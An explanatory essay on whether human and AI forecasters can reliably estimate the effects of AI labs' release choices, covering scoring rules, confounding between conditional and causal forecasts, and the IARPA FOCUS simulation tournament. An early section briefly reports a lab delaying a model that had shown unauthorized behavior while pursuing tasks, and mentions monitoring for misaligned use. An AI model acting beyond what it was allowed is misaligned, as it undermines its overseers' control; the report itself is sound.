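# Can forecasters reliably judge counterfactual AI deployment decisions?

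## The question a lab puts to forecasters before a release

An AI lab has to decide how to release a new model. It can launch now or wait some months. It can sell access to everyone or give it to a few vetted partners. It can keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download. Each option may lead to different levels of misuse, responses from competitors and benefits for users, and the lab has to choose before it can see these results.

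A lab can consult forecasters, who are people, and more recently AI systems, with a measured record of putting accurate probabilities on future events. OpenAI asked forecasters questions of this kind before it launched GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023).

The lab will take only one of its options. If it launches today, nobody will see what would have happened had it waited, so nobody can check the forecasts about waiting by comparing them with what happened.

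### What a lab can choose

A release strategy is the set of choices a lab makes about a model's launch: timing, who gets access, safeguards, publicity, price, and whether to publish the weights.

Labs can and do delay releases. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

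*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lays out six levels of access to a model. From most closed to most open, they are fully closed (nobody outside the developer can use the model), staged release, hosted access (people use the model through the developer's own website or app), API access (outside programs send requests to the developer's servers), downloadable weights, and fully open (the developer also publishes the training data and everything else). More openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a model, but harder for the developer to control what people do with it. Keeping models closed, however, concentrates power in a few rich companies.

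A developer that keeps the model behind its own interface can enforce rules on use, monitor customers and cut them off. This is called structured access, an idea that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane. Publishing the weights gives up these powers for good. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes weights itself, called such a release irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It proposed intermediate stages, such as monitored API access and early access for vetted defenders, and widening access at each stage only when the evidence supports it.

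Labs used much of this range in 2026. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. In June OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the request of the Trump administration (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026), so labs do not always make this choice alone. In mid-July the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and then published its weights. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

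Stages can be much longer than that. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the time to study possible harms. Staged releases can also fail. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A forecast about a staged release therefore has to include the chance that the stages are cut short.

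The other choices get less attention but can matter as much. On safeguards, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring all external use that involves tools for misaligned behavior, which takes significant computing power. A lab can also choose whether to publicize the model with a launch event or release it quietly. On price, *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that a release decision determines only what is available and to whom, and that the outcome depends more on whether people have the resources to use the system and how usable and useful it is to them. Two labs might both offer a model through an API, one cheaply and one at a price only large companies will pay, and see very different levels of misuse and benefit.

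Three launch dates, four access levels and two levels of publicity already make 24 possible strategies, and the lab will observe the results of only one.

### What a lab wants to know

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described the model's launch as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. The same ability can create both the risk and the good uses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, which helps defenders patch them and would help attackers just as much if everyone had the model.

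Labs also care about what their rivals do. OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a launch contributes to a race in which safety standards fall, bad norms spread and powerful AI arrives sooner. Rivals can be very close behind. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) put Kimi K3 near the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, at a slightly lower cost.

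In each case the lab needs a comparison, because some harm will happen and some rivals will launch whatever it does. When Thinking Machines Lab decided to publish the weights of its model Inkling, it mainly asked whether doing so would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. The answer depends on the difference between what would happen with the release and what would happen without it, and only one of those outcomes would ever occur.

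Forecasters also need to be asked about an event that either happens by a stated date or does not. "Will this feed a race?" is too vague. Suppose a lab has finished a model and can release it now or wait six months. The lab worries about spurring its competitors, so it asks whether a rival will launch a comparable model within nine months of today. To give the question a clear answer, it names the rivals in advance and defines "comparable", for example as scoring within some margin of its own model on a list of benchmarks. Nine months covers the six-month wait plus three months in which rivals can react to the later launch.

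It isn't obvious whether an early release would speed rivals up or slow them down. It shows them what is possible and leads their customers to ask for the same thing, which could speed them up. But waiting leaves the market open, and a rival might rush to release first.

Suppose the forecasters put the chance that a rival launches within nine months at 80% if the lab releases now and 65% if it waits. The difference of 15 percentage points is their estimate of how much releasing now raises that chance, which is what the lab hired them to estimate. If the lab releases, it will find out whether a rival launches in that time, which is some evidence about the 80%. It will have no outcome to check the 65% against, because it didn't wait.

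### How to score a probability

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. Numbers matter because words are too vague to check. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, said at a June 2026 panel that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He added that prominent experts have little incentive to be more exact, because they can be proved wrong if they give a number.

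The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a rival launch a 0.9 chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the rival launches and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 0.5 always scores 0.25. Some researchers add a second term for the event not happening, which doubles all the scores. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) uses this two-term version, so a 75% forecast of something that then happens scores 0.125 on its scale and 0.0625 on the one-term scale.

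The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty pay. Say a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*. The score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot control it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging to 0.5 raises the expected score to 0.25.

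A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating their true probability. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the lab penalized forecasters by the distance between forecast and result, rather than by its square, a forecaster who believes 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Forecasters would therefore round to 0 or 1. Either score can be calculated only if a result of 1 or 0 eventually arrives.

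Small differences in Brier scores can reflect large errors in probability. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with top human forecasters. Its paper *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (2026) reports scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.117 for a model from October 2024 and 0.102 for one run a year later. By the formula above, a forecaster who misstated every true probability by 12 percentage points would score about 0.015 worse than one who stated them correctly, which is the gap between those two models. Twelve points is also nearly the size of the whole effect in the invented example.

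A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and one launch provides almost no evidence about it. If rivals launch within nine months after 60% of releases, a forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish one release from another. Good forecasters also need what Tetlock calls resolution, which means giving high probabilities to events that will happen and low probabilities to those that won't.

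### Crowds, superforecasters and markets

The easiest way to improve a forecast is to average several. Suppose one forecaster says 0.6, another says 0.9, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the average forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625. Because the Brier score squares the error, the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. It can still score worse than the best forecaster, as it does here, but the lab doesn't know beforehand who that will be.

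Mellers and colleagues analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events, over two years of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The same people kept doing well, contrary to skeptics' suspicion that success was mostly luck. They tended to be open-minded and good at spotting patterns, knew more about politics, spent longer on questions, and revised their answers more often. Training in probabilistic reasoning and working in teams both helped. Organizers could identify superforecasters, the people with top-ranked records in tournaments like this one, because the answers to its questions eventually became known. One question, for example, was whether the price of oil would pass $115 a barrel by a given date. Mellers and colleagues also point out that people learn poorly where feedback is late or missing.

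AI forecasters have now joined human ones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an AI forecaster as usually a leading general model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This matters to labs partly because AI forecasters cost less. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), whereas a lab could put all 24 release strategies to an AI forecaster for little more than the price of the computing. However, the parity is on ordinary questions about what will happen, not conditional ones.

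A prediction market produces a forecast through trading. In the simplest kind, people buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When the contract trades at 63 cents, observers read the price as a probability of about 63%. A trader who believes the true chance is 70% expects to gain 7 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes it is 50% sells, which pushes the price down. Traders with better information have a reason to bet more, and they lose their own money if they are wrong.

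*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast in either prediction markets or polls, covering 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of forecasters working in teams outperformed the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then corrected the result for systematic over- or underconfidence. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions, which is roughly the situation of a lab asking about the next nine months.

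### The argument for relying on the forecasts

A lab can use forecasts and still make the decision itself. At the Harvard panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wanted prediction to guide decision-makers only up to the point of choice, with people responsible for what comes next. But if the 80% and 65% forecasts make a lab even slightly more inclined to wait, it is relying on an argument with six premises.

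1. The question the lab asks is causal. It wants the chance of a rival launch if it chooses to release now and if it chooses to wait, which can differ from how often rivals launch in the worlds where it happens to do one or the other.
2. Skilled forecasters can estimate effects. The people and AI systems who are good at saying whether a rival will launch are also good at saying how far the lab's release date changes that chance.
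3. The lab can check the answers, or reward accurate ones, without the missing outcome. If it releases now, it has some way to tell a careful 65% from a careless one.
4. Honesty survives when the forecast drives the choice. Forecasters who know that their numbers may delay the launch, and who may have money or strong opinions riding on it, still report what they believe.
5. The skill carries over to AI. A record earned on elections, wars and oil prices is a guide to accuracy about AI models and the companies that build them.
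6. The remaining error is small enough for the decision. If the lab would wait only to cut the chance of a rival launch by at least 10 points, an estimate of 15 settles the matter as long as it is no more than 5 points too high.

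## Conditional, causal and counterfactual forecasts

In the invented example, forecasters gave a rival an 80% chance of launching within nine months if the lab released now and 65% if it waited. The word "if" is ambiguous here. The forecasters may have judged how often a rival launches in worlds where the lab ends up releasing and in worlds where it ends up waiting. Or they may have taken today's world, imagined someone setting the lab's choice, and judged what would follow. The two answers can differ so much that a lab relying on the wrong one would pick the wrong option.

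### Three kinds of forecast

Let X stand for an option, such as waiting, and Y for the outcome, a rival's launch.

A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), is the probability of Y given that X turns out to be true. The forecaster treats X as evidence about what else was happening. For example, if X is a lab waiting to deploy a model and Y is a rival's launch, the forecaster considers what was probably going on when the lab waited and how likely that makes the launch. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) calls this a natural conditional, in which the forecaster learns one true fact about the future and then answers the same question again.

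A causal forecast is the probability of Y if someone imposes X. It is written P(Y | do(X)), in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The "do" means that X is imposed, so X is no longer evidence of whatever usually leads to it.

A counterfactual forecast is a judgment, made after the event, of what would have happened under the option not taken, given what did happen. For example, after a lab releases a model and a rival launches its own, the lab might ask whether the rival would have launched even if the lab had not released its model.

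Before a decision, a lab needs a causal forecast for each option. Afterwards, it needs counterfactual forecasts to learn from the release or to answer people who blame it for the result. Conditional forecasts suit people who don't control the decision. For example, an investor who hears that the lab is waiting should use everything they can infer from this news about the industry. Similarly, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* by FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecaster, recommends that customers use conditional forecasts for ways the world might turn out and a separate tool for choices they control.

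### When the release date depends on the rival

Some new numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose the rival's model is either close to ready or far from it, with equal probability. Its chance of launching within nine months depends on this and on what the lab does:

| | Rival is close | Rival is far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab releases now | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Lab waits | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

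Waiting lowers the chance by 10 points whether the rival is close or far. The last column holds the causal forecasts. They weight "close" and "far" equally, because imposing a date on the lab does nothing to how far the rival has already got:

P(Y | do(release)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(Y | do(wait)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

A real lab doesn't choose its date at random, though. It hears rumors about its rivals, and it may hurry when one of them is close. Say it waits in only 20% of the worlds where the rival is close and in 80% of those where the rival is far. A forecaster who learns that the lab waited now has good evidence that the rival is far, since that is true in 80% of the worlds where the lab waits. The conditional forecasts are

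P(Y | wait) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

P(Y | release) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

Waiting seems to cut the chance of a rival launch by 40 points, four times the true effect.

A different lab might wait more often when a rival is close, because that is when it worries most about a race. Swapping the two percentages, so that the lab waits in 80% of the "close" worlds and 20% of the "far" ones, changes the conditional forecasts of a rival launch to 0.70 if the lab waits and 0.50 if it releases. Waiting now appears to raise the chance of a rival launch by 20 percentage points. If the lab mistook this difference for a causal effect, it would release to slow its rival down, but releasing would actually speed the rival up.

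None of the forecasters has made a mistake here. Each number is the correct answer to the conditional question. The trouble is confounding: a common cause of the decision and the outcome, in this case the rival's progress, makes the conditional forecasts differ from the causal ones. Its size is easy to work out. A close rival is 50 points likelier to launch than a far one, whatever the lab does, so

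P(Y | release) − P(Y | wait) = 0.10 + 0.5 × [P(close | release) − P(close | wait)]

The bracket is +0.6 for the lab that hurries and −0.6 for the lab that holds back, so confounding adds 30 points to the true 10-point effect in the first case and subtracts 30 in the second. If a lab waits in 60% of "close" worlds and 40% of "far" ones, the conditional forecast would be 0.60 for both options, wrongly suggesting that its release date makes no difference.

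Confounding can also make an effect appear where there is none. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in which voters want to avoid a nuclear attack by North Korea. There are seven equally likely scenarios, and the attack happens in two of them no matter who wins, so the causal forecast is 2/7 for either candidate. But Clinton wins in three scenarios and Bush in four, and each group contains one attack. The conditional forecasts are therefore 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush, and a voter who trusted them would choose Bush even though the choice doesn't affect the risk.

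A lab can make the conditional and causal forecasts agree by telling its forecasters everything it knows, but only if it decides at once. In the example, if the lab passed on what it had heard about the rival, forecasters would learn nothing more from its decision. But the common cause can also be an event that has not happened yet, a point made in the discussion below the post *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. If the lab will decide next month and the rival may demonstrate a prototype before then, forecasters have to guess what the lab will have seen by the time it chooses.

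Another remedy is to ask about each state separately (how likely is a launch if the lab waits and the rival is close?) and average the answers, weighting each state by its probability today, as in the causal calculation above. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* judges this impractical for markets because the number of questions doubles with every yes-or-no factor, people disagree about which factors matter, and the list of factors may change while the questions are still open. Ten factors and two options would take 2,048 questions. A lab that worries about only two factors, such as the rival's progress and a possible safety problem in its own model, would need eight, which seems manageable.

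### After the launch

Suppose the lab decided by coin toss to release, and the rival then launched. Would the rival have launched if the lab had waited? The causal forecast of a launch if the lab waited was 55%, but the observed launch is evidence about the rival. It raises the chance that the rival was close from 50% to 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%.

Even so, the table doesn't determine the chance that this rival would have launched anyway. If waiting can only prevent launches, then every rival that would launch after a wait would also launch after a release, and the chance is 0.55 / 0.65, or 85%. But waiting might also provoke some launches, because a rival might see a chance to get in first. If waiting prevents many launches and provokes somewhat fewer, which is consistent with the same table, the chance can be as low as 54%. No amount of data on past releases and delays would distinguish these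 cases, because nobody ever sees the same rival respond to both. Whether the release caused the rival's launch is therefore a harder question than the one the lab faced beforehand.

### A pause that seems to cause disasters

In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the author took the role of a senior policymaker and asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model gave a probability of 62% if the US legislated a pause on training frontier models before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not.

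In the model's written reasoning, the higher risk comes from whatever would force a pause, while reading these numbers as effects would suggest that the pause itself makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely. The model put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, because the president and Congress both opposed strong restrictions. If they passed one within weeks anyway, something must have forced them to, and the model judged that such a world would be "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". That kind of shock makes both the law and the damage likely, as the rival's progress does in the invented example.

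FutureSearch calls the 62% a well-reasoned conditional forecast and blames the question. That seems right, because the forecast could be accurate whether a pause does nothing or prevents a good deal of harm.

FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the example, which opens a post introducing a product meant to fix the problem. It had good reason to choose a striking case, and a law with a 1.5% chance of passing is one, because the less likely an action is, the more a forecaster has to suppose in order to explain it. A lab's choice would reveal less if the lab could easily have gone either way. One example also can't show how often conditional forecasts mislead, or by how much. FutureSearch notes that it did not fix the problem in this example, so it offers no causal forecast for the pause to compare with the 62% and 8%.

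### Asking for an effect

Human forecasters face the same problem. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses a pair of questions about how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government required face masks for at least three months, and how many would die if it did not. Mandates might reduce deaths, but support for them also grows as more people die. A forecaster who was sure that masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate, because a mandate is most likely when the epidemic is bad.

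Their remedy is to reword the question so that it asks for the outcome if the policy is "implemented immediately, holding all else equal in the immediate short-run", and to compare the answer with a baseline forecast without the policy. Forecasters then don't need to imagine how the mandate came about. Karger and colleagues used immediate policies when they asked superforecasters about the government's options during the pandemic. Immediacy matters because a question asked in March 2020 about a mandate in March 2021 would require forecasters to predict the intervening year as well, and then the mandate's effect in every state the country might be in by then.

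They also point out that an unconditional forecast is a poor baseline because it includes some chance that the policy happens later anyway. In the rival example, the two labs whose choices depend on the rival each wait half the time, and the unconditional chance of a rival launch is 60%. Comparing this with the 55% for an imposed wait gives an effect of 5 points, half the true effect. A lab gets a better estimate by asking about each option explicitly.

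"All else equal" is harder to apply to a model release than to a mask mandate. A mandate works largely by keeping a virus from spreading, and the virus doesn't respond to the announcement. A release affects rivals mainly because they respond to it. They study the model, lose customers to it, and bring their own release dates forward. If forecasters held the rivals' plans equal, the effect on those plans would be zero by definition.

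The phrase makes sense if it covers only what is already settled when the lab chooses, such as how advanced the rival's model is and how much computing power the rival has. Everything later should be free to change. FutureSearch builds this into its AI forecaster's instructions with the line "Do not hold everyone else's behavior fixed". It also instructs the forecaster to picture itself in the room with the decision-maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical and include other people's reactions.

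If the lab delays, rivals may suspect that its model is unsafe or disappointing, and act on that suspicion. The causal forecast should include their reaction, because the delay causes it. But forecasters must not themselves treat the delay as evidence about facts it did not cause.

So the lab has to describe the option in some detail. A delay that no rival knows about is a different option from a public delay on safety grounds. FutureSearch makes the same point about donations: an anonymous donation may have a different effect from one that attracts further donors. Its guide to the tool, *Forecast a Decision*, shows a user specifying that no other funder will step in when an application fails. A grant should look more valuable under that assumption than if other donors could fill the gap. Either assumption gives a sensible causal question, but a donor who confused the two would misjudge the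 grant.

For the release decision, a lab might ask forecasters to suppose that it publicly commits today to launching in six months and no sooner, without giving a reason. Forecasters would assume that everything before the commitment is unchanged and that everyone is free to react afterwards. They would then estimate the chance that one of the named rivals launches a comparable model within nine months. The question about releasing now would use the same wording except for the commitment.

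### FutureSearch's four conditions

Besides wording, FutureSearch relies on four conditions that it holds allow its forecasts to be read causally: someone specific is deciding, the decider supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. The author drew these conditions from experience with conditional questions that went wrong, and acknowledges in the post that they have no basis in theory.

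Having a single decider does not rule out confounding. The lab in the rival example decides alone, and confounding still reversed the sign of the effect. A FutureSearch employee gives another case in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*: a donor's gift is evidence that a project will succeed, because the donor would not have funded it otherwise. A single decider isn't strictly necessary either, since the choice of a committee that decided by coin toss would reveal nothing. FutureSearch's guide seems to drop the condition, as it recommends the tool for anything that someone decides, including "a regulator or a government". Labs may not meet the condition, since OpenAI, for example, restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

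Giving forecasters the context behind a decision largely prevents them from treating the decision as evidence about other things that affect the outcome. If they already know everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, they have nothing left to infer from the decision. This would be demanding for a lab, which would have to share unpublished test results and whatever it has heard about its competitors. FutureSearch's main demonstration was a set of forecasts for 18 AI safety grants at three funding levels. According to its guide, the published run gave the forecaster no context from a donor. The forecaster did have the public proposals.

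A decision made soon leaves less time for new common causes of the decision and the outcome to arise. This applies whether the decision made today is to release or to wait.

The lab's options differ most on the last condition. The lab can't recall published weights, but it can end a delay at any time, and probably will if a rival looks ready to launch. The worlds in which it does wait six months are then disproportionately those in which no rival came close to launching, which brings the confounding back. The question above is therefore about a commitment made today, though forecasters still have to judge whether the lab would keep it.

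The conditions are sensible advice for writing such questions, but there is little evidence yet that the resulting forecasts are accurate. FutureSearch cites its forecaster's record on ordinary questions and its own judgment that the forecaster's explanations are as good as a great human adviser's. The grant forecasts give the advocacy group ControlAI a 39% chance of reaching its target for parliamentary support with no grant and 70% with $1 million. The outcomes will be known only at the end of 2028, and by then ControlAI will have received only one amount of money, so nobody will be able to check the 31-point difference.

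### How accurate conditional questions have been

Simpler evidence should exist, because forecasting sites have run conditional questions for years, and in many cases the condition was met.

Metaculus, a site where members of the public post probabilities, lets users pair two questions. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Google's parent company, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion in value, depending on whether Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value dropped below $1 trillion, the 44% forecast would get a Brier score of (0.44 − 1)² = 0.31 and the 56% forecast would not be scored.

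Metaculus hopes its conditional pairs will help people understand the impact of policy decisions, but it suggests pairing events that share a common driver as well as events where one causes the other. A pair with a common driver can't be relied on to show a decision's impact. The research organization Ought was more careful when it posted an early series of such questions on the site. In *Possible Worlds Series*, amanda@ought warned that it is difficult to tell where the causality comes from, though she still expected the comparisons to inform people about the impact of decisions.

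Neither Metaculus nor Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, seems to have published separate accuracy figures for conditional questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* examines the site's yes-or-no markets but leaves out cancelled ones, including conditional markets whose condition wasn't met. It groups any whose condition was met with thousands of ordinary markets. People still cite conditional markets as evidence for decisions. In a comment on *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets*, a Manifold newsletter writer conceded that it had been "sloppy" to use one to justify Gretchen Whitmer as Kamala Harris's running mate.

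Real-money markets have not produced a clear record either. In 2008 the betting exchange Intrade listed contracts on what would happen under each party's presidential candidate. *Intrade's Conditional Prediction Markets (2008)* described them as possibly the first major test of conditional markets. The contracts paid out only if the candidate won and the event occurred, so readers had to divide the price by the candidate's chance of winning to get a conditional probability. In *How well did the subsidies that I provided for some Intrade contracts promote price efficiency?*, the sponsor reported more volatile prices but little sign that they were more efficient.

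Central banks have used conditional forecasts for longer, often publishing what they expect for a given path of interest rates. Yet *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, said there had been little work on evaluating them. Lee and colleagues work at the institute that runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that uses real-world questions, and they consider such benchmarks poorly suited to conditional questions of either kind.

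Even if someone compiled the missing record and it was excellent, it would cover only the option taken in each case. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call a set of forecasts "observationally correct" if it is right about every option that might actually be taken, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right about the options that have no chance of being taken. If a lab is certain to release a model, its forecasters could be observationally correct whatever they predicted would happen if it waited.

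An unlikely option has almost the same problem. If the chance of a pause is 1.5%, a forecaster who believes 62% but reports 32% expects to lose only 0.015 × 0.3² = 0.00135 on the Brier score.

Pooling many questions would provide outcomes for both branches, because some labs release and others wait, but scoring would still favor accurate conditional forecasts over accurate causal ones. Suppose the questions cover many labs like the one that hurries when its rival is close. A forecaster who puts the chance of a rival launch at 0.80 if the lab releases and 0.40 if it waits is perfectly calibrated on both branches but overstates the effect of waiting by 30 percentage points. Another forecaster gives the causal answers, 0.65 and 0.55, and gets the effect exactly right. Each of those answers is 15 points from the observed launch frequency, so this forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.15² = 0.0225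 on average, which is more than AI forecasters improved over a year on ForecastBench. A lab that hired by Brier score would therefore choose the forecaster who misjudges the effect of waiting.

Checking forecasts against each other doesn't help with this either, though it needs no outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters (2024)* tests, among other things, whether an AI forecaster's probability for one event, multiplied by its probability for a second event given the first, equals its probability for both, allowing for some noise. An AI forecaster that gives a 50% chance that the lab waits and a 40% chance of a rival launch if it does should give a 20% chance of both. Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust the forecaster. But the forecasts for the lab that hurries and the lab that holds back would both pass, even though they disagree about whether waiting helps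 or hurts.

To check the 10-point effect itself, someone would have to see what the same rivals do both after a release and after a delay. Lee and colleagues note that the real world provides "only a single timeline", and they turned to simulated worlds, which they can rerun from the same starting point with a different choice.

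## Counterfactual forecasts scored in simulated worlds

A simulation is a computer program that plays out an imaginary world, such as a strategy game or an epidemic. Researchers can save that world at one moment, change one thing and run it forward. Most simulations involve some chance, so researchers run each version many times and count how often an outcome occurs, which gives them a known answer to a counterfactual question about that world.

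Suppose someone built a simulated AI industry with the numbers from the invented example, in which a rival launches within nine months with probability 0.65 if the lab releases now and 0.55 if it waits. Running each option 1,000 times would produce roughly 650 and 550 launches. Random variation would typically shift the 10-point difference by only about 2 points.

They could then compare any forecast *f* with the observed frequency *q* for both options. Lee and colleagues use (*f* − *q*)², the penalty term in the expected Brier score. For the lab that hurries when its rival is close, the causal forecasts score better than the conditional ones in simulation, because the researcher picks the launch dates. On real launches the conditional forecasts scored better, because the lab picked its own dates.

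### The FOCUS tournament

When intelligence analysts draw a lesson from a failure, they make a counterfactual claim that acting differently would have worked. When nobody can check such claims, people tend to judge them by their politics. Tetlock (2015) recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015* that in the early 1990s he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president, and that their answers were "statistically interchangeable with ideology".

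IARPA, the US intelligence agency that sponsored the tournament in which Tetlock's team identified its superforecasters, set up a program called FOCUS to measure how accurate counterfactual judgments are. It explained on its page *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that little research had done this.

The news site Quartz published the results of the first round, in which four teams competed. The Good Judgment team had 30 superforecasters, who answered 100 questions over a year. Raytheon BBN, a research company, recruited volunteers through advertisements in Dayton, Ohio, and kept those who did well enough on intelligence and personality tests. Charles River Analytics, another research company, entered the third team. Students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University were the control group and received no extra training in counterfactual forecasting.

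The questions came from four simulations. In Civilization V, computer players build rival empires. CritterWorld simulates the spread of species, ReconBlindChess is a form of chess in which players can't see their opponent's pieces, and PurplePox simulates an epidemic on a fictional island.

IARPA banned machine learning, as Tetlock explained in 2019 in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. The teams also couldn't read the game's code or rerun a game with their own changes, because analysts can't do the equivalent with real history.

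### What if the river had dried up?

For one Civilization question, forecasters received a 57-page report on a finished game in which the Inca had become the leading power around turn 400 and were far ahead of everyone by turn 500. The forecasters had to judge whether the Inca would still have ended up ahead if the river around their capital had dried up at turn 0.

Ezra Karger, a superforecaster who later co-wrote *Reciprocal Scoring* and the papers on ForecastBench-Sim, began without opening the report. IARPA had let his team run 50 practice games with six civilizations each, which gave him 300 examples of a civilization's population at turn 150. His teammate Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist who had never played Civilization, started with the report and summarized what mattered in about 200 words.

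They considered the river only after that, searching players' forums, questioning teammates who knew the game and arguing over video calls. Losing a river seems like a handicap, but it might also have made the Inca look less threatening early on, so that other civilizations attacked someone else.

Teams couldn't determine the river's effect from the practice games. They could compare civilizations that had a river with those that didn't, but this conditional comparison would overstate the river's value if riverside capitals also tended to have better land. The Inca's success in the reported game didn't establish the effect either. The computer players act partly at random, so an empire that won once may have been lucky. The researchers measured the river's effect over many reruns, in which luck could vary. Quartz did not publish how much the river mattered.

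### Who did best

The superforecasters came first, with a team accuracy score 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's. Raytheon BBN came second at 0.37, and Charles River did about as well as the control group. The superforecasters won three of the five rounds of Civilization V and every round of the other simulations.

If the control group's scores followed a bell curve, a score 0.6 standard deviations above their average would beat about 73% of them. That advantage is clear but not overwhelming. It is also relative, so a lab can't use it to determine whether the higher-scoring forecasters typically misjudged an effect by 3 percentage points or by 30.

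Raytheon BBN's volunteers had no forecasting record, so people can apparently do fairly well without one. They followed an eight-step process that alternated between working alone and talking as a group, to stop teams from agreeing too early. But the company had also screened them, and each spent 40 hours on the work over two weeks, so the process may not fully explain their results.

PurplePox was the hardest simulation to predict. Forecasters got data for one county and had to estimate what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early. Karger trained an epidemic model on the data, and both he and Rich found it very helpful to talk to epidemiologists who had volunteered as advisers. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers then asked the epidemiologists for their own forecasts. Mellers said these were "way off", although the epidemiologists knew the type of model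 behind the simulation. The superforecasters were the most accurate team.

This comparison is informal. The winning team's own researchers made it without giving figures, and the superforecasters had advice from the epidemiologists. But it is consistent with what Tetlock told 80,000 Hours about forecasting the game Civilization. Some people who knew a lot about the game did badly, while some who knew little did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. A lab might get better forecasts by having its engineers brief the forecasters than by having the engineers make the forecasts.

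When Quartz wrote about FOCUS, nobody had published research on the results, and no full comparison of the four teams seems to have appeared since. In its summary of the program, IARPA claims that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past and mentions hundreds of participants, but gives no accuracy figures. Lee and colleagues, including Karger, cite IARPA's 2017 briefing and the 80,000 Hours interview but no results.

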